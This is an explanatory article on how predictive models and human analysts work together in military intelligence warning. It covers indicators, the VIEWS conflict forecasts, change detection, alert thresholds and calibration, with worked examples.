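# AI predictions and human analysts in military intelligence warning

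## What warning analysts do and where a predictive model fits

Indications and warning is the part of intelligence work that watches for signs of hostile action and alerts those who can respond. Warning analysts go through satellite images, intercepted messages, press reports and informants' accounts to try to judge whether another state or an armed group is preparing to attack. They receive more material than they can review, so intelligence agencies use software to help choose what analysts look at first. Some of this software only finds objects in images. A predictive model uses past data to estimate how likely a future event is, such as an attack on a certain town within the next week.

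The value of a predictive model depends on which of the analyst's tasks it takes over, and finding things in images is only one of them.

### Indicators, capability and intent

Indicator lists took shape in the late 1940s. Cynthia Grabo, who had spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, traces them in her 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence* to the Berlin blockade and other early Cold War crises, when small informal groups began to list the things a foreign power might do before it went to war. An indicator is an observable event or condition that is more likely if someone is preparing an attack, such as a call-up of reservists, units leaving their home bases for forward positions, or an army requisitioning civilian trucks. When something on the list happens, analysts have an indication. Grabo thought the word well chosen because an indication is a symptom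 of what may come and never proof.

Most indicators also turn up in peacetime, which limits how much any one of them is worth. Bayes' theorem, which Grabo describes as one aid to weighing evidence, puts a size on it. The odds of an attack after seeing the indication equal the odds before, multiplied by this ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{indication} \mid \text{attack in preparation})}{P(\text{indication} \mid \text{no attack in preparation})}$$

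Suppose units leave their bases in nine of ten cases where an attack is coming, and in three of ten ordinary months because of exercises. Departures are then three times as likely before an attack as in an ordinary month, so seeing one triples the odds of an attack. If the odds were 1 to 99 before the sighting, they are now 3 to 99, which is still only about a 3 percent chance.

Indicators help analysts judge both capability, which is what the other side's forces could do, and intent, which is what its leaders have decided to do with them. Capability is easier to observe because analysts can count tanks and aircraft, although Grabo notes that it has also been grossly misjudged. Intent is harder because a political decision can't be counted, and governments can easily fake or suppress political signs. Almost everyone read the German-Soviet pact of August 1939 as a sign that war was close,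 whereas Japan in 1941 avoided any political move that might have pointed to Hawaii. Very large military preparations are some evidence of intent. Grabo judges that if a sudden build-up exceeds any defensive need, the leadership probably intends to use it or expects to have to.

Software that counts vehicles in images mainly provides evidence of capability, and someone still has to infer intent. That inference may be getting harder to make from images. Greg Ryckman, special advisor to the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told an intelligence summit in August 2026 that the first signs of hostile action could be economic or diplomatic, according to ClearanceJobs (2026), a news site for people with security clearances. Such signs seldom appear in satellite images.

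### Tactical and strategic warning

Davis (2003), in a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, defines the goal of tactical warning as identifying in advance the time, place and manner of a specific attack. Strategic warning concerns whether and why an attack might come. It informs leaders that the likelihood or character of a threat has changed, early enough for them to change their readiness and usually before anyone can name a date. Grabo distinguishes the two by how much time is left. In her usage, tactical warning comes when the attacking forces are already moving or can no longer be recalled, which leaves a commander almost no time to redeploy.

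Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, would drop both terms. His study of the warning literature and practitioners' views found that people use them in contradictory ways. He proposes replacing them with four functions, which range from exploring possible threats to giving a decision-maker an explicit message. For predictive models, though, the old distinction still marks a real difference. The question of which stretch of road insurgents will mine this week has many past cases and a quick answer, while the question of whether a neighbouring state has begun to consider invasion has few precedents and may take a year to answer.

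### Why warnings fail

A warning can fail because nobody collected the information, because analysts had it and misread it, or because the people who received a sound judgement did not act on it.

Gaps in collection alone seem to be the smallest cause of warning failures. Grabo holds that misperception and faulty analysis caused most of them, and that some apparent gaps began as errors of judgement. In 1941, for example, the United States had the means to search for the Japanese task force but did not fully use them. *GEOINT 2026* (SpaceWatch.Global, 2026) reports a similar view from Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, nearly four decades after Grabo's monograph. He said that recent failures in support of Ukraine were "almost never collection failures" but failures to bring information together. Lynch was arguing for more sharing among allies, so his remark is hardly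 neutral. Hindsight also makes this view look stronger than it is, because investigators who know the outcome can pick out the telling report, while the analysts received it among many others that they could neither confirm nor refute.

When analysts misread a situation, they have often started from an assumption that nobody tested. In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, CIA analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. According to Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, they based this judgement on the belief that Iraq needed several years to recover from its war with Iran, which they shared so widely that they rarely examined it.

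The German attack on Western Europe in 1940 shows how a good warning can be ignored. In the first months of the war Hitler repeatedly postponed the attack, often at the last minute. The Dutch military attaché in Berlin had an excellent informant, the deputy of Admiral Canaris, who headed German military intelligence. The informant's warnings were valid when he gave them, but date after date passed without an attack. Grabo writes that by the time of the last warning, the earlier ones had bred disbelief, and neither the French nor the Dutch alerted their forces for the attack of 10 May.

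If warnings were judged only by whether an attack followed, those earlier ones would count as false alarms, even though the informant was right about the plan. This is a problem for anyone who wants to train or grade a predictive model on such outcomes. Warnings also reduce the trust of the people who receive them, and any system that raises many alerts has to account for this.

Warning can also fail only in part. Davis reads the public record before 11 September 2001 as showing that intelligence gave a strategic warning, and that officials received and believed it but did not take protective measures to match. The attack still came as a tactical surprise. Davis's paper comes from a CIA centre, which has some interest in concluding that intelligence gave warning. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues more generally that warning outcomes lie on a spectrum between full success and complete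 failure.

### Why agencies want models now

Misreading and inaction may cause most failures, but officials who argued for AI in 2026 mainly cited the volume of data. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, told Congress in April that the agency expects the data it ingests to more than triple by fiscal year 2032, or grow by about a fifth every year from 2026 (Bredenkamp (2026), in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*). In remarks that AFCEA's *Increasing the Pace and Agility of Intelligence* (2026) reports, Ryckman also said that the opportunity to inform a decision has been narrowing and that intelligence has to be "fast enough to be relevant".

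Bredenkamp was defending a budget request, but the complaint is old and credible. Grabo described crises in which raw reporting could overwhelm analysts and they had no time to revisit reports from a few weeks before. She also thought that the most accurate warnings tend to come from patient review of weeks or months of evidence, and she wanted some analysts to do nothing else. If a model processes the daily intake and analysts spend the saved hours on this review, it helps them avoid misreading the evidence as well as handle its volume. If they spend those hours on more incoming images, the gain is much smaller.

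### One report on its way to a commander

Take an invented example. A satellite photographs a rail yard forty kilometres from a disputed border, and the picture shows armoured vehicles on flatcars.

A model can help decide where a satellite should point before any image is taken. According to ExecutiveGov, the US Air Force has experimented with predictive sensor tasking, in which software uses live data to help direct sensors, though the purpose was to speed up targeting.

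Each downloaded image joins a queue of thousands, which software helps sort. Computer vision marks the objects in each one so analysts can look first at the images that seem to matter. NGA analysts use a platform called Maven for this. *National Security Space Programs* (Markham, 2026), the testimony of the agency's deputy director, credits Maven with millions of detections and more than 30,000 active users. Combatant commands, the major operational headquarters of the US armed forces, report that it cuts the time to detect an object of interest by as much as 80 percent "in some cases". This figure is the users' own best case and measures search time, so it doesn't show whether any commander got a warning sooner.

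The next step is detecting change. Software compares the new image of the yard with last month's and flags forty loaded flatcars that were not there before. Markham says change detection and similar tools now do about 30 percent of "basic analytic work," but does not explain what counts as basic or how the agency measured it.

A predictive model may then combine the detection with many other inputs, such as fuel deliveries, recent shelling, reports of call-ups and the season, to estimate the probability of an attack across this stretch of border within two weeks, say 12 percent. If the probability is above a threshold that someone chose beforehand, the system raises an alert.

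An analyst opens it and looks at the image. The analyst cannot tell from the rail yard alone whether the other government has announced an exercise, whether ammunition is also moving, or whether the analyst's own side did something last week that would make this a defensive step. Grabo insists on the last question because an analyst who does not know what friendly forces are doing can mistake a response to them for preparation for an attack.

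If the analyst decides that the threat is real enough to report, a language model can help draft the report. According to ClearanceJobs, Ryckman described an arrangement in which the technology produces a strong starting point from the available information, and analysts who understand its sources and methods build on it. The analyst's office then checks the text with other agencies, settles the wording and sends it to a commander, who has to read it, believe it and decide whether to move troops.

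### Alerts and warnings

The 12 percent is an alert, a model's signal that a place, time or event deserves an analyst's attention. The message to the commander is a warning, a judgement by an analyst or intelligence body that a threat is likely enough to need a response. The US Department of Defense's *The Defense Warning Network* (2013), the directive that governs the department's warning work, defines a warning as "a communication and acknowledgment of dangers", so someone must receive it as well as send it. Grabo writes that a warning is useless if it exists only in an analyst's mind, and that the decision-maker must know he has received one.

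Watch officers raised alerts before predictive models existed. Grabo describes round-the-clock centres where these officers scan incoming reports and notify the right analysts of anything abnormal. A model that raises alerts does some of the watch officer's work, but the warning analyst still has to make the judgement.

Errors also differ in their consequences. A false alert takes some of an analyst's time, while a false warning can lead to a mobilisation, which is expensive, alarms the public and may even provoke the attack it aimed to deter. Analysts can't use a fixed probability to decide when an alert should become a warning, because the right response depends on its expense and risks and on the losses it might prevent. Grabo gives the example of Pearl Harbor, where a judgement in early December 1941 that there was even a 10 percent chance of attack would probably have prompted the United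 States to disperse its fleet. The same 10 percent might not justify calling up reservists along a disputed border. Someone has to weigh these consequences, because a probability of attack does not include them.

### How much the machine does alone

With a human in the loop, a person must act before the machine's output takes effect. The alert about the rail yard, for example, goes no further until an analyst forwards it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. In that case, the alert appears at once on a command post's screen, and a watch officer can withdraw it. Under full automation, the output takes effect and nobody is in a position to stop it.

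US officials favour the phrase "in the loop", but they qualify it. Bredenkamp said in May 2026 that NGA wants humans in the loop "on decisions that matter the most" and AI to handle volume, speed and pattern recognition (Breaking Defense, *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT*, 2026).

Suppose the sorting software had ranked the rail-yard picture nine-thousandth on a day when analysts opened only the top five hundred. There would have been no alert for anyone to reject, and the commander would have heard nothing. The agency could still truthfully claim a human in the loop, since a person approves every warning that goes out, even though the system is fully automated for pictures that nobody opens.

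Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or lack of an alert without enough checking, adds to the danger. Small Wars Journal's *Drowning In Data* (2026), a commentary that presents AI as partial relief for overloaded analysts, lists this bias among the new weaknesses the technology brings, along with invented content and manipulation by an adversary. But overloaded analysts without software also leave pictures unopened, and they choose which to open by habit or order of arrival. An agency can find out which method misses more only if someone deliberately opens a sample of the low-ranked pictures.

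## Choosing what to predict and what data to use

Before a model can rank the rail-yard picture, its designers have to decide what it should look for. A commander can ask "will they attack?", but the designers have to define an event that someone can count, choose a place and period to count it in, and find records of past cases. They make these decisions before choosing an algorithm, and the decisions determine much of what the model will miss.

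### Turning a question into a target

Designers first choose which event to predict. For the disputed border, they could define an attack as any shelling across the line, or as a crossing by at least a battalion. Shelling happens often enough to supply plenty of examples, but the commander would ignore many of them. A battalion crossing is much closer to what the commander is asking about, but it may never have happened. Public systems usually count deaths, because records of deaths exist. For example, the World Resources Institute's *Conflict Forecast* (2024) predicts whether conflict will kill at least ten people over the next 12 months.

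A yes-or-no target of this kind does not distinguish ten deaths from ten thousand. VIEWS, a public forecasting system run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, used to forecast only whether conflict would occur. Its *Technical report presenting the new prediction model* (2022) explains that the developers added forecasts of the number of deaths so that users could judge how severe a conflict might become.

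The next choice is the unit of place and time. An officer who has to send a patrol wants a small area and a short period, but events are rarer in smaller units. VIEWS forecasts conflict deaths per month for whole countries and for grid cells half a degree on each side, about 55 kilometres near the equator. In its data, 87 percent of country-months and 99 percent of cell-months have no such deaths, according to *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a forecasting contest that the VIEWS team organised.

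The lead time has to cover both the delay before data arrive and the time someone needs to act. Contestants in the VIEWS challenge had data up to April 2024 and forecast from July, so even their nearest forecast was for three months after the last record. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint report by the US think tank Special Competitive Studies Project and a centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, found that different kinds of model work over different periods. Some score a country's political instability years ahead. Others forecast the outcome of an expected event, such as an election, over months. Models that try to predict where something will happen often forecast a week or less ahead, and their users apply them to narrow areas such as the Taiwan Strait.

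The input data need to change about as fast as the thing to be predicted. A country's political institutions and infant mortality barely change from month to month, so they can help identify which places are at risk but are little help in predicting when violence will start. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne et al., 2025; revised March 2026) notes that the record of recent violence is often the only detailed, fast-changing data available. Most forecasts therefore rely mainly on that record, which makes them weakest where no fighting has yet taken place.

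Each past case also needs a label, the recorded outcome that serves as the right answer during training. VIEWS takes its labels from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which records deaths mainly from news reports. An intelligence agency could make its own labels, but it would face the same problem as the Dutch attaché's informant, because a government can plan an attack and then call it off. The label would then be "no attack", and training on that case would lead the model to discount real preparations.

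The last choice is how to test the model. If designers split their months at random between training and testing, they may test the model on April after training it on March and May. They should train it on earlier data and test it on later data, using only training cases whose outcomes were known when the forecast would have been made. To forecast December 2018 from data ending in October 2017, Mittermaier and colleagues could train only on cases up to August 2016, the last whose outcomes fourteen months later were already known. A forecast published before the event is a better test, since nobody can tune a model to results that don't exist yet. The VIEWS challenge included such forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025, and PRIO ranked the entries on a leaderboard as each month's results came in.

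### Detecting a change from the normal pattern

One kind of model doesn't need data on past attacks. It learns what is normal for a place and raises an alert when something is different.

US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, tried this in its Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE) of 2020 and 2021. Breaking Defense described them as virtual trials of software to help commanders decide faster. The third ran from 8 to 15 July 2021 with all eleven combatant commands. Its scenario began before a conflict with a major power broke out and focused on threats to supply routes.

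In Defense One's *AI Gives 'Days of Advanced' Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment*, General Glen VanHerck, who led the command, explained the mechanism using the example of a car park. Software counts the cars at a location of interest over a period of time and calculates the average. Operators set how large a change triggers an alert. The alert prompts someone to point another sensor, such as a satellite, at the site for a closer look, and any warning comes after that.

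VanHerck did not describe the statistics. In the simplest version, the software measures how far today's count $x$ lies from the usual average $\mu$, in units of the usual day-to-day spread $\sigma$:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a car park outside a barracks normally holds 120 cars, with a standard deviation of 15, and today it holds 180. Then $z$ is 4, and if the operators set the limit at 3, they get an alert. The alert means that today's count is unusual, but it doesn't measure how likely an attack is, since the cars may belong to families at a passing-out parade.

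VanHerck's main claim was that the software gained time. "I'm talking not minutes and hours, I'm talking days," he told reporters, as quoted in The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He said that in the past analysts might not have looked at a given satellite image at all, whereas software now examined it within minutes. If so, the gain came from reading images sooner, and only for images that would otherwise have waited to be read.

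Little published evidence supports the claim of "days" of warning. Defense One, The War Zone and Breaking Defense report the general's statements, but not how many alerts there were, what share proved important or how the results compared with those of analysts who worked without the software. The most specific figure, "three additional days of notification", comes from his interview with Breaking Defense, where he used it in a hypothetical about the Russian build-up near Ukraine in the spring of 2021. He was also about to ask senior Pentagon officials to adopt the tools. The mechanism is plausible, but a hypothetical can't show whether a real enemy's preparations would have stood out from ordinary traffic.

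### Estimating the probability of a defined event

The other kind of model starts from past cases in which the event did or did not happen. VIEWS is a good example because its developers publish so much about it, though it serves a different purpose from military warning. The United Nations and several governments use such forecasts to plan prevention and relief. PRIO (2026) reports to one funder on a $700,000 grant for a VIEWS project called People in Need.

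For each country or cell, the inputs describe the situation in a given month: how many people have died there recently, how long ago the last deaths occurred, what happened in neighboring areas, and about a hundred other measures of climate, population, geography and the economy. The label is the number of people killed some months later in state-based conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government. During training, the model learns which combinations of inputs were associated with later deaths. It then applies those patterns to the current month's data, and VIEWS publishes new forecasts every month for up to three years ahead.

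The model that Mittermaier and colleagues entered in the VIEWS challenge has two stages. The first is a large set of decision trees, each of which groups similar past cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone died in this cell last month or in a neighbouring cell. It uses these groups to estimate the probability that at least one person will die. The second stage, which they trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many people will die. If the first stage gives 30 percent, the model draws a death toll from the second stage for 300 of every 1,000 simulated outcomes and sets the other 700 to zero.

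The result is a spread of possible outcomes, which is more useful for warning than a single figure. An average forecast of 1.2 deaths could mean a 60 percent chance of two deaths or a 1 percent chance of 120, with no deaths otherwise. A warning analyst would treat these two cases very differently. Hegre and colleagues point out that before large-scale violence breaks out in a quiet place, the best single forecast is usually close to zero, so a low but alarming risk shows up only in the spread.

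Scoring a spread is harder than scoring a single number. The challenge used mainly the continuous ranked probability score, in which lower is better:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbb{1}[x \ge y]\big)^2 \, dx$$

Here $F(x)$ is the forecast probability of at most $x$ deaths, $y$ is the actual number of deaths, and the bracket equals 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. The score adds up the gap between the forecast and the outcome over every possible death toll.

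If a cell has a 1 percent chance of 120 deaths and a 99 percent chance of none, a forecaster who states exactly those odds will average a score of about 1.188 over many such cases, where lower is better. One who always says "zero" will average 1.2. The perfect forecast scores only 1 percent better, although it is the only one of the two that could warn anybody. Mittermaier and colleagues ran into this problem with real data. Their models beat the simple benchmarks almost everywhere, but by margins so small that the team had to run a simulation to check whether the differences meant anything. They concluded that the differences probably reflect sizeable improvements, which came from the places with conflict.

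### How well VIEWS has done

In December, PRIO (2025) published the most recent VIEWS results, which give expected deaths for 2026. For three wars, it also listed the deaths recorded by then in 2025.

| Conflict | Forecast deaths, 2026 | Recorded deaths, 2025 to date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine | 28,300 | 59,600 |
| Palestine/Israel | 7,700 | about 14,000 (to October) |
| Sudan | 4,300 | about 7,200 |

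All three forecasts are far below the current toll. PRIO's reasons include the Gaza ceasefire and the possibility of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza ending, and it concedes that VIEWS forecasts tend to be conservative. The forecast for Sudan had more than doubled within a month, which is a useful sign of where the toll is heading even if the predicted number is wrong.

PRIO also says that VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of ten in 2023. The press release doesn't compare these results with simply reusing the previous year's list, which might also do well because wars tend to last. Hegre and colleagues report that in an earlier contest that VIEWS organised, where teams had to predict the change in deaths, a rule that always predicted no change beat most of the models on common measures.

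Outside researchers have judged VIEWS more harshly. Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, compared it with their own model over the year from August 2024. At the grid-cell level, VIEWS's forecasts explained about 17 percent of the variation in deaths on average, compared with 58 percent for theirs. The comparison may be unfair to VIEWS, because they counted deaths from all organised violence, including gang fights and massacres of civilians, while VIEWS's main forecasts are for state-based conflict.

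The advantage of Iacus and colleagues' model over VIEWS varied by month. In August 2024 its root mean square error per cell, a measure that weights large misses heavily, was less than half that of VIEWS. In January and February 2025 both models' errors jumped to about 27 and then 50, with hardly any difference between them. A single cell may explain the jump. Across 13,110 cells, missing about 3,100 deaths in one cell in January and 5,700 in February would produce errors of that size. The two figures add up to almost exactly the year's toll of 8,814 in the deadliest cell, on the border between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, where rebels took the city of Goma in late January. Iacus and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. If it is right, their model outperformed VIEWS in ordinary months but not in the two months when a warning would have mattered most.

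VIEWS can also forecast too much violence. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) looks at the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in 19 cells, but only 7 cells had that many. Its map looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. ShapeFinder, a rival model that the paper promotes, forecast 8 such cells. This is a single example picked by ShapeFinder's developers, but one would expect this blur from a model that relies mainly on recent violence. Other public tools have a similar problem. WRI warns users that half of its conflict predictions are false positives.

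A military warning system would probably benefit from both methods. Change detection can flag activity that has never come before an attack, but it also produces many alerts about parades and roadworks. A model like VIEWS estimates the probability of a defined event, but it has little relevant data when an attack looks unlike past ones. Analysts could use the model's probabilities to decide which car parks to monitor, and then feed it the car park data, which would be more recent than last quarter's death toll.

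### Rare events, new tactics and false trails

Large attacks are rare, so models have few examples to learn from. Mittermaier and colleagues tuned their models on 4.4 million cell-months, of which fewer than 0.4 percent, or up to 17,500, contained any deaths. Many of those cases come from the same few wars and so repeat much of the same information. Invasions of one state by another are far rarer. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that most datasets on conflict and instability hold dozens or hundreds of examples, when tens of thousands would be desirable. A model trained on twenty past invasions with a hundred inputs can easily find a pattern that fits all twenty by chance.

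Conditions also come to differ from those in the training data, a problem that engineers call data drift. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes how models of shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. It also gives an example closer to military use, in which software that learned to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is different. Operators can't always tell when a model has got worse.

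In war some of the drift is deliberate, because insurgents who lose men on one road will use another. The defender's response also changes the data. If a model predicts an ambush and a patrol prevents it, the record shows no ambush, and a model retrained on that record will rate the road as safer than it is. Retraining is still necessary, but a model can learn a new tactic only after the tactic has produced some cases.

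An enemy who knows roughly how the software works can also deceive it. In the barracks car park example, suppose the software compares each day's count with the average of the previous thirty days, and the enemy adds two cars a day. After two months the count has doubled from 120 to 240, yet on a typical day it is only about 31 cars above the recent average. The steady rise has also widened the recorded spread to about 23, so $z$ stays around 1.4 and seldom comes near the limit of 3. A fixed baseline from before the build-up would catch this, but it would also raise an alert every time the barracks legitimately grew. Balakrishnan and colleagues add that an adversary may hide or corrupt the data, and that people who intend to deceive are hard to represent in training data.

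Gaps in reporting cause errors that are harder to notice. News coverage depends on whether reporters can reach a place and whether editors think it newsworthy. Mittermaier and colleagues judge that the location and number of deaths in recorded events are accurate enough for their purpose, but nobody knows how much violence goes unrecorded. A model trained on such data predicts reported violence, so if journalists flee a province, the forecast for that province may fall as the killing gets worse. Testing on later data will not reveal the error, because the test labels come from the same newspapers. To detect it, an agency would need a second source, such as satellite images of burned villages.

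### Collectors who find what they were told to seek

Collectors can also bias the data without lying. The best-known case is RYAN, a Soviet programme named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence told their officers in Western capitals to look for signs that NATO was preparing a nuclear first strike, such as lights burning late in government offices and blood drives. Much of what is known comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence. By his account, his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow took the reports as evidence that one was.

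Bayes' theorem shows how much this can distort an estimate. An officer who must report lit windows will find some whether or not NATO is preparing an attack, so the report should not change the odds. If headquarters instead believes that each report triples the odds, five reports would turn odds of 1 to 99 into 243 to 99, raising the estimated chance of attack from 1 percent to 71 percent with no new information about NATO.

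The KGB also had a computer model. According to a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, it combined some 40,000 weighted factors into a measure of Soviet strength relative to the United States, whose strength it fixed at 100. The KGB regarded a score below 40 as dangerous, and by 1984 the score had fallen to about 45. The score measured relative strength, so it pointed to an American attack only on the assumption that Washington would strike once it was far enough ahead. The model never tested that assumption, though its score looks more objective than a note about office windows. Reports from officers ordered to look for an attack could hardly correct the assumption either.

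A modern system can repeat the mistake faster. If an alert sends a satellite to one rail yard, analysts will find more there than at yards nobody photographed, and the extra findings may go back into the model as evidence that the yard is dangerous. One defence is to record why each picture was taken. Another is to keep photographing some places at random, so that the model has a fair sample of days when nothing happened.

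### Whether AI can predict a crisis

Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded in April 2025 that no existing AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints or forecast their implications with high accuracy. They had reviewed three years of literature and interviewed officials, academics and companies in Britain and the United States. They attributed the problem to scarce data and to the difficulty of predicting what individuals will do. For example, a leader may act on impulse, or a street vendor whom no agency is watching may set off a revolution.

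Probasco and colleagues make a related comparison with weather forecasting. The weather follows well-understood physical laws and forecasters observe it in great detail, yet they can predict it reliably only about a week ahead. Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. Someone who watches a fair coin land many times can learn that heads comes up half the time, but still can't predict the next toss. An order to attack may be similarly unpredictable if the leader has not yet decided whether to give it.

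There is some evidence on the other side. The 2025 report mentions that a company, Rhombus Power, used AI to make "reportedly accurate" predictions of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But this is one success, known from a press account, and it doesn't show how often the same system predicted invasions that didn't happen.

Work from 2026 mostly agrees with the finding, at least for statistical models that use public data. The revised paper by Mittermaier and colleagues shows that such models can beat simple rules up to a year ahead, so conflict is not pure chance. It also says that current systems are much better at identifying places at risk than at predicting when violence will erupt, and *The geometry of conflict* shows how much maps of at-risk places can overpredict conflict. Neither study tests large language models, which have improved greatly since the 2025 report, or models with access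 to classified intelligence. Contests in which large language models answer questions about future events measure something different, and a good score would not by itself show that a model can identify the week of an invasion.

Balakrishnan and colleagues propose using AI for two more modest tasks. It would track the conditions that make conflict more likely, and quickly work out what might follow after a shock. They compare this to mapping the dry wood and predicting the path of a forest fire without knowing when someone will strike the match. For the disputed border, a model could estimate each week how ready the other side's forces are to move, a question with many past cases and an answer that analysts can check. The analyst would still have to judge whether the other side's leaders will give the order.

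## Deciding how many alerts to raise

A warning model estimates the daily probability of attack for every place it covers, and most of these probabilities are tiny. Someone has to choose the threshold for an alert. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also produces many more false alerts, which leaves analysts less time to examine each one. A better model eases this trade-off but does not remove it. The right threshold also depends on things outside the model, mainly how valuable analysts' time is and how much harm an early alert could prevent.

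### One hundred sites for a year

In an invented example, a model estimates each morning the probability of an attack that day at each of 100 sites. Over 365 days, this makes 36,500 site-days. Attacks occur on 365 of them, so the base rate (the share of cases in which the event happens) is 1 percent.

Each site-day ends in one of four ways: a true alert (TP), a false alert (FP), a missed attack (FN) or a quiet day without an alert (TN). Three rates follow from these counts:

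$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Recall is the share of attacks for which the system raised an alert. The false-positive rate is the share of quiet site-days on which it raised an alert. Precision is the share of alerts followed by an attack.

Suppose a low threshold gives 80 percent recall and a 5 percent false-positive rate, while a high threshold gives 60 percent and 1 percent. An analyst needs half an hour to check an alert.

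| | Low threshold | High threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True alerts | 292 | 219 |
| Missed attacks | 73 | 146 |
| False alerts | about 1,807 | about 361 |
| Precision | about 14% | about 38% |
| Analyst hours per day | 2.9 | 0.8 |

The high threshold removes four fifths of the false alerts but doubles the misses. With 100 sites, one analyst could handle either workload. A system watching 10,000 sites at the same rates would need about 36 analysts on eight-hour shifts at the low threshold and about 10 at the high one.

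At the low threshold, 86 percent of alerts are false, even though the false-positive rate is only 5 percent. That rate is the share of quiet site-days that trigger an alert, and there are 99 quiet site-days for every attack. The model flags 80 percent of attacks, so by Bayes' theorem an alert multiplies the odds of attack by 16 (80 divided by 5), but this raises them only from 1:99 to 16:99. If attacks came on one site-day in a thousand, only 1.6 percent of the model's alerts at this threshold would be correct.

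Stefan Axelsson described this problem for computer intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, a paper from the US Army Research Laboratory, complains that the field still has no clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate must be. The term is also used loosely. *Cry Wolf* (2020), a paper on experiments with security analysts, reports that the "false alarm rate" of intrusion detection systems is often above 95 percent, but it uses the term for the share of alarms that are false (one minus precision). Anyone buying a warning model needs to know whether the seller means that share or the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm.

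### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a model gets right. A model that never raises an alert is right on 36,135 of the 36,500 site-days, so it is 99 percent accurate even though it finds no attacks. Both thresholds are less accurate than that, at about 95 percent for the low threshold and 98.6 percent for the high one.

Although most of its alerts are false, the low threshold is still far more useful, because its alerts cover less than 6 percent of the site-days but include 80 percent of the attacks. An analyst who checked the same number of site-days at random would find about 21 attacks in the year instead of 292. Only about one in 470 site-days without an alert has an attack.

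### When an alert is worth checking

Let $p$ be the probability of an attack on a site today, $C$ the cost of checking, and $L$ the loss that a check would avert if an attack is really coming. Without a check, the agency can expect an avoidable loss of $pL$. With a check it pays $C$ and, if the analyst always reaches the right answer, avoids that loss. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

$$pL > C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

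The threshold should be $C/L$, where $L$ covers only the damage that someone could still prevent. If a garrison can't move or call for help in time, even a correct alert prevents very little damage, and the analyst's half-hour is better spent elsewhere.

An agency deciding whether to lower the threshold should compare $C/L$ with the precision of the alerts this would add, not with average precision. Assuming all the old alerts remain, lowering the threshold in the example adds about 1,518 alerts, of which 73 are real. The new alerts therefore have a precision of 4.8 percent, well below the 14 percent average. The agency spends about ten hours checking alerts for each additional attack it finds. It should lower the threshold if averting an attack is worth more than that time, which few commanders would dispute.

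The same argument would justify more checking than most agencies could do. Below the low threshold, 73 attacks remain among some 34,400 site-days. Checking all of those would take about 236 hours for each attack found, or six working weeks for one analyst. If a check can save lives, that time is worth spending too, and the rule would have analysts check every site every day. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on computer security alerts, even describes the damage from a wrongly discarded alert as unbounded. If $L$ were unbounded, $C/L$ would be zero and the rule would have analysts check every alert, however unlikely the threat.

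In practice, analysts are scarce, so an hour spent on an unlikely site takes an hour from a more likely one, or from the patient review of months of evidence that Grabo wanted. The loss from each check is therefore whatever the analyst would otherwise have found in that time, which can be worth much more than half an hour's pay. This loss is greater when the team is busy, so the alert threshold should be higher then.

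Some teams avoid putting a price on a missed attack. Instead, they decide how many misses they can accept and discard as many alerts as that limit allows. For software that filters alerts before an analyst sees them, Ndichu and colleagues give a typical limit of under 2 percent of true alerts. In the example, such a filter could lose no more than five of the 292 true alerts. This limit is easier to agree on than the value of a life, but it still implies a price that nobody has had to defend.

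### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

The cost rule compares $p$ with another number, so $p$ has to be right as a number. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Of all the site-days to which it gives 5 percent, about 5 percent should bring an attack:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{model gives } p) = p$$

Suppose $C/L$ is 2 percent, and the model gives 5 percent to a group of sites where the true frequency is 1 percent. Analysts will check all of them, even though the checks aren't worth the time. If the model errs in the other direction, they will skip sites they should have checked. A model can make either error and still rank the sites correctly. For example, halving every probability leaves the order unchanged, but analysts working down the list may stop too soon.

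A calibrated model can also be useless. One that gives every site 1 percent every day is perfectly calibrated in the example and offers no help in choosing between them. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the average squared difference between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

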